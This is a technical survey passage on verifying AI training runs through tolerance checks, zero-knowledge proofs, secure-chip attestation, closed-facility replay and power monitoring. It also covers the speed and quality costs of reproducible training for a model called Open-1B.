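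The actual differences between chips are much smaller than the calculated limits. The TAO team ran each model on four types of GPU with 50 inputs, recorded how far the results of each operation differed, and tripled the largest differences as a safety margin. For the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the limits.

To find out whether that gap was dangerous, the team tried to change each model's answer by adding small errors that stayed within the limits:

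| Limit on errors | Highest success rate, BERT-large | Highest success rate, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, worst case | 58.6% | 12.6% |
| Calculated, errors partly cancel | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured, then tripled | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits also raised no false alarms in tests on 1,000 honest inputs. They were safer than the mathematically guaranteed limits, which attackers could exploit, but they depend on the team having tested the right chips and inputs. A new GPU or software version can require new measurements. All of these results are for running finished models in FP32, and the paper only sketches how the method would extend to training.

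*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies measured limits to training itself, mainly for companies that pay someone else to adapt an open model. Its test differs from proof-of-learning in three ways. It compares gradients, because later steps such as clipping can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It looks at the whole spread of differences, because one overall distance can hide a change to a few numbers. For example, the distance is 0.001 whether a million numbers each differ by 0.000001 or a single number differs by 0.001 and the rest match. It a​lso sets its limits from a short early run on several types of GPU, because differences between honest runs tend to be largest at the start of training.

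Across ten GPUs, the test wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest results when the training setup stayed the same. When the team reused the limits for other datasets, settings and GPUs, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055 percent and reached 1.1 percent at worst. The test detected every simulated shortcut, including skipped data and lower precision. It also withstood an attack designed to stay within the limits, while proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data each failed against that attack in at least one setting. This is good evidence that the test works against the attacks Su and colleagues thought of. They claim to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients, and they leave out attacks on the optimiser's stored values.

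In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the auditor does a complete training run to set the tolerance. The auditor then compares summary statistics, such as the size of the gradient at each step, before repeating randomly chosen stretches of training. In tests on three networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, this wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 percent of honest runs. None of the statistical detectors tested could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics, so only repeating the computation exposed those. The check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because of the auditor's own run, which makes it practical for a small scientific model but not for a large language model.

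### The case for and against a tolerance

Approximate checks are attractive mainly because the trainer can use normal, fast software. The deterministic settings in TAO's tests slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent, and OVIG adds 14.3 percent to the computation needed for training, including the audit but not the initial measurements. Some of these checks also work on finished runs. Pythia's developers hadn't prepared for this kind of audit, but they had published checkpoints and the exact order of the data, so Choi and colleagues could test Pythia.

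TAO also argues that most users don't need bit-identical results, because small rounding differences rarely affect what a model does. That seems right for a customer who worries that a provider skipped half the training or used a lower-precision number format. It's less convincing for someone worried about a backdoor, because a trainer who plants one can choose the small differences deliberately.

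Small differences can also add up. Under exact replay, if every step passes, the final weights must be right. With a tolerance, each check starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so the auditor accepts the error from the previous stretch and then allows a new one. In the ResNet-20 experiment, which ran for 78,000 steps, the honest error for one step was about 0.001 times d_ref, the distance between two unrelated models. If a trainer could push the weights that far in the same direction 1,000 times, the total change would be about d_ref. Honest errors mostly don't build up like this because they point in different directions. It's unclear how much a trainer could achieve in practice, since later training may undo some of the changes.

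A tolerance also makes disputes harder to settle. With exact replay, one honest auditor can prove that a claim is false to anyone who repeats the step. Under TAO, an auditor can do this only when an error exceeds the looser, calculated limits. For smaller errors, a committee repeats the operation and votes, so the result depends on most of its members being honest. OVIG also assumes that most of its auditors are honest.

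Honest trainers would also face false alarms in a full audit. If OVIG's average error rate of 0.055 percent applied independently to each of Open-1B's 810 stretches, an honest run would have about a 36 percent chance of at least one rejection. Auditors could repeat a rejected stretch on other machines, but they would still have to judge whether the remaining difference was innocent.

Exact replay also works on models larger than Open-1B, at least for fine-tuning. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that deterministic replay matched every bit in all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But the trainer has to choose deterministic training before the run begins. For models that already exist, an auditor who can get the checkpoints and data will usually have to settle for an approximate match.

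## Checking a run whose data and weights stay secret

Public replay needs public data and checkpoints, and most frontier developers release neither. A developer that keeps both secret could still let outsiders check a run by proving facts about it cryptographically, having a secure chip sign a record of the code it ran, or letting auditors replay steps inside a building that no data can leave.

### Proving a training step without revealing it

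A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A trainer might prove, for example, that it has a batch and a set of weights matching two published hashes, and that one training step on them gives weights matching a third hash. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the batch or any weights.

This can work because checking a calculation is often much easier than doing it. Suppose the trainer claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B. Instead of multiplying them, the auditor picks a list of random numbers, r, and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. Take these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

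A = (1, 2; 3, 1), B = (2, 0; 1, 1), C = (4, 2; 7, 1)

If r is (5, 3), then Br is (10, 8), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (26, 38). If the trainer had changed the last entry of C from 1 to 2, Cr would be (26, 41) and the check would fail. For matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, computing the full product takes about 8.6 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this shortcut, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 12.6 million. Zero-knowledge proofs use related shortcuts on hidden values that the trainer has already committed to.

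This approach suits additions and multiplications, but neural networks also need other operations, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) turns ReLU into multiplication by having the trainer supply each number's absolute value and a marker *s*, which is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. For −3, the absolute value is 3 and *s* is 0. The proof shows that 3 × (2s − 1) equals the input, −3, and that 3 × s equals the correct output, 0. In the backward pass, the same marker shows which gradients to set to zero.

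The zkDL system can combine proofs for different layers and training steps without following the order of the original run. The same independence lets Open-1B's auditors check steps out of order. An earlier version of the paper, listed by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) in July 2023, reported times of under a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters. The later version reports a much shorter time for a smaller network.

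*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system in which each new proof also confirms the previous one, so the last proof covers the entire run. However many steps the run had, this proof is 1.36 megabytes and an auditor can check it in 103 milliseconds.

The largest model in this line of research is OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, which was used with VeriLoRA. VeriLoRA proves a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, in which the trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, so the proof doesn't have to cover updates to the original weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report VeriLoRA's proving time for OPT-13B in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

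| System | Kind of training | Parameters | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Eight-layer network, 64 images per batch | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 image network, batch size 16 | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning of a language model | 13 billion, nearly all frozen | About 250 seconds |

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work of proving a whole training run grows in proportion to the number of steps. Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take about 3.4 years even for Kaizen's test model, which was 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

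These proof systems also use different arithmetic from GPUs. They calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so a developer first has to convert the model's fractions into whole numbers. The developer must then either train with the converted numbers or prove a calculation that differs slightly from the one the GPUs did.

### A design for proving frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design that would prove the GPUs' floating-point calculation itself, for models as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has built it. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list thirteen open problems.

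The trainer would begin by publishing one hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure:

commitment = H(H(description) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(w₀))

The auditor would then pick random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer would prove that one training step on them follows the description. This would tie the commitment to a real computation before the main run begins.

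At every later step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in each layer, including the layer's input and output, and links them to the roots from the step before. But a trainer who produces all the hashes could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The design therefore adds devices that hash the traffic between machines in the cluster, creating a record the trainer doesn't control. The auditor owns and installs these devices in the stronger version, while network cards in the cluster sign the hashes in the weaker one. Neither version covers traffic between GPUs within a machine.

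After a stretch of training, the auditor signs the record so that the trainer can't change it, and only then reveals which step, array and entries to check. The trainer reruns the necessary part of that step and proves that the chosen entries match the published roots and follow from the committed inputs. If the values crossed the network, the proof also compares them with the traffic record.

The auditor checks only some entries because the matrix shortcut doesn't work with rounding. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves different additions in different orders, so with floating-point numbers even a correct product would usually fail the check. The proof therefore has to cover every multiplication and addition behind each checked entry, which takes roughly 90 small equations per multiplication-addition pair. At the proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, 1,024 GPUs would take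 about 14 hours to cover every entry of one large multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, and about 7 seconds to cover 4,605 entries.

Open-1B would be easier to prove in this respect, because most of its large multiplications already use 8-bit integers with 32-bit totals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the shortcut would work directly on this arithmetic, although no frontier model trains entirely that way.

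### What 4,605 samples would catch

As with random checks of training steps, each additional sample lowers the chance of missing every false entry. If 1 percent of the entries are false, an auditor who samples 4,605 entries has a 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ chance, or about 10⁻²⁰, of missing all the false ones.

If only one entry in 100 million is false, the same sample misses it 99.995 percent of the time. With 1,000 false entries, it would still miss all of them about 95 percent of the time. To find a single false entry with 95 percent probability, the auditor would have to check 95 million entries. Arrays of this size are normal in large models, and one weight matrix in Llama 3.1 405B has about 872 million entries. If the trainer altered one value and computed the rest honestly from it, every later value would be consistent with the altered one, so the auditor would have to sample the altered entry itself.

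The 10⁻²⁰ figure also applies only to arrays that the auditor chooses to check. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers and ten checks of complete steps. With 126 layers and six roots per layer, the trainer would publish about 76 million roots, so the 10,000 small checks would cover roughly one in 7,600. The ten complete checks would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a single falsified step. Checking at this level would probably miss a backdoor hidden in one step, whereas a full public replay of Open-1B would catch it.

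The design is much better suited to limits on the amount of training. The EU AI Act, for example, applies extra rules above roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and regulators currently rely on developers to report their own totals. Under the design, each proof would update a running total and show that it is still below the declared limit. If a trainer secretly used twice the declared amount of data, half the steps would contain undeclared examples, and seven random checks would find at least one such step with 99 percent probability:

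1 − (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.992

To detect 10 percent more data than declared, the auditor would need 49 checks. Extra training steps would create extra traffic between the machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with about $326,000 for their broader set of checks. Both amounts are small compared with the $100 million they assume training costs.

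### What the design still lacks

Most of these figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from deterministic training on a model with seven billion parameters, but they only estimated the proving speed and acknowledge that their estimate may be optimistic. They expect 1,024 GPUs to take about seven hours to prove a complete step on 2,048 tokens, whereas a main-phase step in Open-1B's training processed 4.7 million. Proving a step of that size would take far more computation, so the auditor would probably check only a small piece of it.

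The first version would also leave out much of current frontier training, including reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. All three are among the thirteen open problems. Another is matching the bytes sent over the network to the arrays the trainer committed to, because the standard communication software doesn't guarantee a stable format.

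The chips pose another open problem. The design's basic proof for a matrix multiplication adds numbers one after another with standard rounding. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's tensor cores instead add them in groups and cut off surplus digits. The designers acknowledge that each type of GPU currently needs its own hand-built proof rules. They also expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and have no reliable way to tell those errors from tampering.

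Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the riskiest milestone is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradients. In their overview of open problems, they write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million parameters or more. This is wrong as written, because zkDL and Kaizen both prove training, including the backward pass, for networks with ten million parameters. They cite zkDL earlier in the same paper.

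In their detailed description of the problem, the designers make the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. zkDL and Kaizen don't contradict this, since both convert floating-point numbers to another format and neither was tested on a language model. The designers aim to prove gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit, for a language-model network of at least a million parameters. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if that turned out to be impossible.

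### Certificates signed by secure chips

Attestation avoids expensive proofs by having hardware sign a statement about the code it ran. AICert, the proof of concept that Aguirre and Millet describe, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. When the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software, and the TPM adds each hash to a running value:

value ← H(value ‖ hash of the next component)

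Changing any component, or the order of the components, produces a different final value. AICert then adds the training instructions, the data and the finished weights. The TPM signs the result, and an outsider can compare it with the value the approved software should have produced.

The certificate contains hashes, so in principle a trainer could keep the data secret from the public and show it only to a regulator. The 2024 version can't do this, because it accepts only data that is publicly available online. It also covers only fine-tuning and runs only on GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Aguirre and Millet published it, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested how well it withstood attack.

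Attestation lets the trainer use ordinary, fast software, and nobody has to repeat the computation, but the auditor has to trust other people's hardware. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists the parties that users have to trust: the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. Someone with access to a signing key could certify a run that never took place. If the server is rented, the auditor may also have to trust the cloud provider.

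Current secure chips also give limited protection against people with physical access, so a sensitive site would need enclosures that prevent or record tampering. The chips typically don't suit large-scale training or models with several terabytes of weights. *Summary* (2026), a verification guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

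Only a handful of companies make these chips, and a government is unlikely to accept a certificate that depends on a company under a rival state's control. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips built for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. But Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judges that states could use purpose-built hardware to verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years.

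Even a genuine certificate shows less than a replay does. It identifies the program that ran, but a faulty circuit could have corrupted the result without changing the program. A certificate would also show that the trainer used the declared dataset even if someone had planted a backdoor in the data. Aguirre and Millet therefore overstate what AICert can do when they write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor. They themselves list its inability to detect poisoned data as a limitation.

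### Replay inside a closed facility

Replay could also work on secret data if the data never left a guarded building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes such an arrangement for parties that don't trust each other. Devices on the data centre's network record its traffic, and the operator commits to those records before anyone knows which ones the auditors will check. Computers in an isolated facility then repeat the work behind a few randomly chosen records. Small, simple devices do the hashing and comparing, and control what information can leave.

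Neither side needs to trust the other's equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a version of this check in which several different trusted machines repeat the same computation. Each side could provide a machine it trusts, and both would have good reason to accept matching results. If the machines use different chips, though, an exact match requires bitwise reproducible arithmetic. Otherwise, the two sides have to negotiate a tolerance, and each will suspect the other's motives for wanting it.

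The restriction on outgoing information can be very tight. If each check released only one bit, for pass or fail, 10,000 checks would reveal at most 1,250 bytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so nobody could smuggle them out this way. But a valuable training trick might fit, so the developer would still care who designed the devices and what code they ran.

Moving training into such a facility is harder than moving finished answers. One training state of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 4 terabytes at Open-1B's ten bytes per weight, and an auditor needs a state for every stretch of training they replay. The facility also needs guards, inspections and protection against hidden transmitters for as long as the agreement lasts.

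In the design, zero-knowledge proofs could replace the building if they improve enough. Its author, Cankaya, has since called version 0.2 out of date, having underestimated how soon such proofs might become practical. Cankaya also sees promise in ways of collecting evidence that are less intrusive than network devices.

### Runs that nobody declared

All of these methods test only declared runs. A valid proof, certificate or successful replay for one run gives no information about a second run in another building. A developer could submit a small, harmless run for checking while training a larger model elsewhere.

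To rule out undeclared training, an auditor has to account for the computers as well as the declared run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods for finding unauthorised training or data centres. Some need little or no access from the suspected country, some need its permission, and some need rules about advanced hardware.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect training that could work inside a known data centre. A Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, measured the current going into a GPU for 23.4 hours while the GPU was idle, training a model or answering queries with a finished one (inference). Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows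 that contained training, even when the operator used one of five tricks to hide it. When training alternated with inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs with one monitor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need a way to combine the signals, or a second check that takes very little effort.

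A more serious weakness is that someone has to record what permitted work looks like. In Kimpson's test, when the operator trained a model during that recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work, so the auditor would have to supervise the recording closely. Current measurements are also of limited use if an agreement permits some training, because the pattern Kimpson's monitor detects could then come from permitted training.

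Sensors can't help with a data centre that nobody knows about. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal for the United States and China to keep their AI chips at monitored sites, with auditors in chip factories tracking new chips to those sites. It predicts that each country would be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were under observation. If a country had a million chips, up to 15,000 could still go unobserved, nearly as many as the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B. That limit would slow a secret programme considerably, but it wouldn't rule out a large run.

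Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that unmonitored computers undermine nearly every restriction on AI research, even those that don't mention computing. Lifland wants companies to start by reporting how they divide their computing between research, safety and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. This order seems sensible, because a proof about one run is much less useful if nobody knows what the company's other chips are doing.

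### Should agreements allow training?

Researchers who want to slow AI development disagree about what an international agreement should verify. One option is to allow training within agreed limits and check that developers respect them. The other is to stop training on monitored computers and allow only inference from approved models.

Inference is easier to check than training, partly because the model doesn't change. An auditor can reproduce an answer from the approved weights and the recorded input. Reproducing a training step also requires the optimiser values, and the step produces new weights that the next check depends on. A rule that allows inference but forbids all training is also simpler, because nobody has to decide whether a secret training program is acceptable.

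A ban on training could also work without a detailed record of every computation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes several physical and technical restrictions, including wiping the machines' memory every few minutes so that developers lose new checkpoints before they finish copying them. Recomputing a sample of the outputs would leave little room to send hidden data out of the building. According to the paper, any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and a workaround would take at least a year to find unless AI greatly accelerated the research. That exception is a weak point, because a developer could use the permitted inference to look for a workaround.

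Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference checks because they are easier. Lui doesn't oppose these checks or propose rushing into training checks, which are arguably more demanding. But training checks could allow some training to continue, which could make an agreement easier to accept, especially for a developer who needs to correct a model's faults or update its knowledge. A complete ban on training would prohibit that work along with attempts to build much more capable models.

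Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because most of the computing can go into generating attempts at problems, as it does in Templar Research's system. A developer could generate the attempts on monitored machines as ordinary inference, then train on them using a small hidden cluster. Replaying the inference would confirm that the approved model wrote the text, but couldn't show what the developer did with it afterwards. An inference-only agreement would therefore need controls on large collections of outputs as well as on the machines that produce them.

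*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that an agreement to limit training can't rely on checking only totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of computing used for training. Such totals reveal little about what a developer is building. Zero-knowledge proofs could show compliance with more detailed rules, but someone would first have to write rules that separate dangerous training from harmless training, including for methods that don't exist yet.

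Approving models for inference is also difficult. An agreement might permit only models that have passed safety tests, but MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Verifying which model is running is of limited use if the tests can't show whether it's dangerous.

The two options can follow one another. Lui notes that the AI 2040 plan proposes verified inference first and verified training later. *AViD Workshop 2026* participants similarly treated proving which model is running as the more tractable problem and training as a direction for future research. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo Design, a company that works on verification hardware, gives both as examples of what states might want to prove.

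The case for starting with inference is stronger for an agreement in the next year or two, because tools for verifying inference are closer to use. But that is a poor reason to postpone research on verifying training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification tools have to exist before negotiations start, since governments are unlikely to accept limits they can't check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, also recommends more research and testing, and considers how the two countries could develop tools that both trust.

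Neither option is ready for an agreement signed today. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a pause on training would currently mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verified inference could allow the data centres to reopen. If the 36-month estimate for proofs of pre-training is right, those proofs would arrive around mid-2029. Any state that wanted to permit large training runs before then would have to rely on closed facilities, secure chips or the developers' own reports.

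## What reproducible training costs

Training Open-1B on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues measured the speed of PyTorch, the standard software for training language models, on the same cluster. At that speed, the run would have taken just over four days. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $9,400 instead of $64,000.

The extra time goes into slower arithmetic, slower communication between machines, and hashing. Reproducibility also cost Open-1B some quality, though only indirectly. A main-phase step on the cluster's six nodes (machines with eight GPUs each) breaks down roughly like this:

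| Part of the step | Time |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, and communication within each node | 19 s |
| Adding gradients across nodes | 2.6 s |
| Hashing | 6 s |
| Whole step | 28 s |
| Whole step in PyTorch, without hashing | 4.2 s |

The cluster adds gradients across nodes and hashes its state once per step, whatever the batch size. The median step time therefore less than doubled, from 28 to 47 seconds, when the batch size doubled in the late phase.

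### Slower arithmetic

Model FLOP utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the calculations a model needs. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition.)

utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU)

Open-1B needs about 11.25 billion operations per token. PyTorch processed 288,000 tokens per second on one node, or 3.24 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The node's peak is about 8 × 10¹⁵, so utilisation was 40.5 percent. A well-tuned run can do better. Amirkhanyan and colleagues report up to 57.4 percent for their retraining of OLMo on Google's chips.

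| Software | Tokens per second, one node | Utilisation | Tokens per second, six nodes | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 40.5% | 1,136,000 | 26.6% |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 3.3% | 129,100 | 3.0% |
| RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 5.9% | 217,500 | 5.1% |

On one node, 16-bit RepOps was about 12 times slower than PyTorch, probably because RepOps rounds after every floating-point multiplication and every addition, in a fixed order. Tensor cores can't do this, so RepOps has to run on the GPU's general-purpose cores, whose peak speed on an H100 is about a fifteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit peak.

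Integer sums are exact in any order, so the 8-bit version can use tensor cores. It still ran only 1.8 times as fast as the 16-bit version, partly because much of the model stays in floating point. The output layer, for instance, which holds about a fifth of the weights used in matrix multiplication, remains in 16-bit. The 5.9 percent figure is also generous because it compares 8-bit work with the H100's 16-bit peak, and the chip's 8-bit peak is about twice as high.

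The 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one node but only 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed because the cluster had a slow network. PyTorch finishes its arithmetic sooner than RepOps, so it spends a larger share of each step waiting for the network. On a faster network the gap would probably widen again. Neither figure includes hashing. With hashing on, as it was for the released run, Open-1B trained about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch on six nodes.

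### Adding gradients in a fixed order

Each node processes its own share of the batch, so the cluster has to combine six sets of gradients before it can update the weights. NVIDIA's standard communication library, NCCL, chooses an order of addition to suit the network. Open-1B's software always adds them in the same pairs:

((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

An auditor with one computer can calculate the six sets one after another and add them in this order. The computer doesn't need to store all six at once, because it can add g₁ and g₂ before it calculates g₃.

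NCCL cuts the gradients into pieces and passes them around a ring, so each node sends about the same amount of data however many nodes there are. In the fixed-order version, the nodes exchange their complete gradients in every round. The fixed-order version took 1.13 times as long as NCCL on two nodes, 1.59 times as long on four, and 3.54 times as long on six (2.8 seconds against 0.8).

Four nodes finish in two rounds with this method, but six have to split into a group of four and a group of two, then use extra rounds to combine the groups' totals and send the result to every node. A round took about 0.6 seconds, and eight nodes need only three rounds, so eight would probably have finished sooner than six did.

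### Hashing and storage

Open-1B's software copies the training state from the GPUs to the host computer's memory before hashing it. Each node holds a full copy of the state, divided among its eight GPUs, so adding nodes doesn't reduce the work per GPU. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step regardless of the number of nodes, and its share of step time grew from 4.9 percent on one node to 21.4 percent on six as steps got shorter.

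Donaghy and colleagues expect hashing time, more than any other part of the slowdown, to shrink. They plan to hash on the GPUs, which they think will nearly eliminate it. Measurements by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make that plausible, although their design hashes different arrays from Open-1B's. Reading the necessary data from GPU memory slowed training by 0.2 percent, and a basic program that also processed the data slowed it by 1.6 to 3.3 percent. Even if hashing took no time, Open-1B would still be 5.2 times slower than PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues think they can speed up the rest too, but don't say by how much.

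A trainer could also hash less often. Hashing every hundredth step would take less than 0.1 seconds per step on average. An auditor could still tell whether each 100-step stretch ended in the right state, but not which step was false if it didn't.

Open-1B needs about 13 terabytes of storage, which is a minor expense. For a 405-billion-parameter model, 810 checkpoints would take about 3.3 petabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the weights from only the latest 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes, and estimate that storing them would cost less than 0.1 percent of the training budget. To check older steps, a trainer would have to keep the weights from every step or rerun training from occasional checkpoints.

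### The loss of quality

Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic to recover some of the speed they had lost by making training reproducible. To measure the effect on the model, they trained the same design in 16-bit PyTorch on the same data in the same order. The gap in loss between the two runs grew slowly, and after 400 billion tokens the 8-bit model, Open-1B, had a loss about 0.2 nats higher (nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). This means Open-1B typically gives the correct token about 18 percent less probability than the 16-bit model does.

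Training Open-1B in 8-bit precision to process more tokens may have been the wrong choice. On six nodes, reproducible 16-bit training ran at 59 percent of the 8-bit speed, so in the same time it could have processed about 240 billion tokens instead of 400 billion. Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell only from 2.61 to 2.58 between 250 billion and 400 billion tokens, so a shorter run would have ended with only slightly higher loss. Higher precision might have lowered the loss by more than that, although the difference between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions would have been smaller at 240 billion tokens than at 400 billion.

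The 8-bit format also made training less stable. It represents each weight as a whole number multiplied by a scale factor, and the usual method learns these scale factors during training. About 2,000 training steps into an early attempt, the scale factors had drifted so far that the size of the gradient in the first layers passed 1,000, compared with a typical 0.13 for the whole model in the final run. The team fixed this by recalculating the scale factors from the weights at every training step, which adds about 2 percent to the training time.

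Open-1B also does worse than OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model of similar size that saw 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many:

| Benchmark | OLMo 2 1B | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 31.9 | 25.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 50.1 | 30.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 67.5 | 48.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions with four choices) | 26.9 | 25.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 26.1 | 36.2 |

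Neither model does much better than guessing on MMLU. The comparison can't separate the effect of 8-bit arithmetic from the effects of less data and a different mix of sources. But the slowdown explains much of why Open-1B trained on less data, because PyTorch could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens in the 27.8 days it took to train Open-1B.

### Repeating a run on the same hardware

Making a run reproducible slows training far less if the run only needs to be repeated on its original hardware. According to Rhyner and colleagues, NVIDIA reported in October 2026 that deterministic training with Megatron Core, its software for large-scale training, takes 2 percent longer than ordinary training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a Llama model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s, mostly from the backward pass of attention.

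*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why that backward pass is slow. Hundreds of processors inside the GPU add their contributions to shared gradients, normally in whatever order they finish. In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, they add them in a fixed order, and each processor sits idle until its turn. This reduces the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9 percent.

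DASH keeps the fixed order of addition but rearranges the work so that processors rarely have to wait. In the simplest case, with three processors and three blocks of gradients, the schedule looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
| Processor 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 1 |
| Processor 3 | Block 3 | Block 1 | Block 2 |

No two processors need the same block at once, and block 1 always receives its contributions from processors 1, 3 and 2, in that order. Language models need a more complicated schedule because each token attends only to earlier ones, which gives some processors more work than others. On NVIDIA's H800, DASH made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

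Yang and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its DeepSeek-V4 model deterministic. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix library, whose method varies with the size of the problem, with its own. In the backward pass, each processor writes its results to a separate area of memory, and the GPU then adds them up in a fixed order. The system is also batch-invariant, so the result for one text doesn't depend on which other texts the GPU processes alongside it. DeepSeek reports that its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases, while an earlier set of batch-invariant programs lost about 20 percent of its matrix-multiplication speed.

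Tensor parallelism is harder to make reproducible. It divides each weight matrix among several GPUs, which must add their partial sums inside every layer before the model can continue. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fast method for this addition isn't deterministic for arrays above 128 megabytes. The deterministic settings reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent, so each exchange takes roughly three to nine times as long. They propose writing a special program for this addition. Their estimate of 1.6 to 8.2 percent doesn't cover runs that use tensor parallelism.

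### Why the overheads differ so much

The low percentages and Open-1B's slowdown are the prices of different guarantees:

| System | What can change without changing the bits | Reported extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing: same GPUs, same division of work | 2% |
| CertiSum | Number of GPUs, division of work, AMD or NVIDIA | 12–60% at larger input sizes |
| RepOps, as used for Open-1B | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA or Apple GPUs | 420–580%, without hashing |

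The clearest evidence comes from EasyScale, a system that offers two of these guarantees. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as under 1 percent when all the GPUs are the same type, and 236 percent when results must match across GPU types. That test used image networks, so the exact figures may not apply to language models.

Even on one type of GPU, a deterministic program can give different results when the division of work changes. Rhyner and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model 32 questions in 16-bit deterministic mode. When they asked the questions one at a time, the model repeated its answers exactly. When they asked four at once, 3 of the 32 answers changed, and when they also divided the model among four GPUs, 7 changed.

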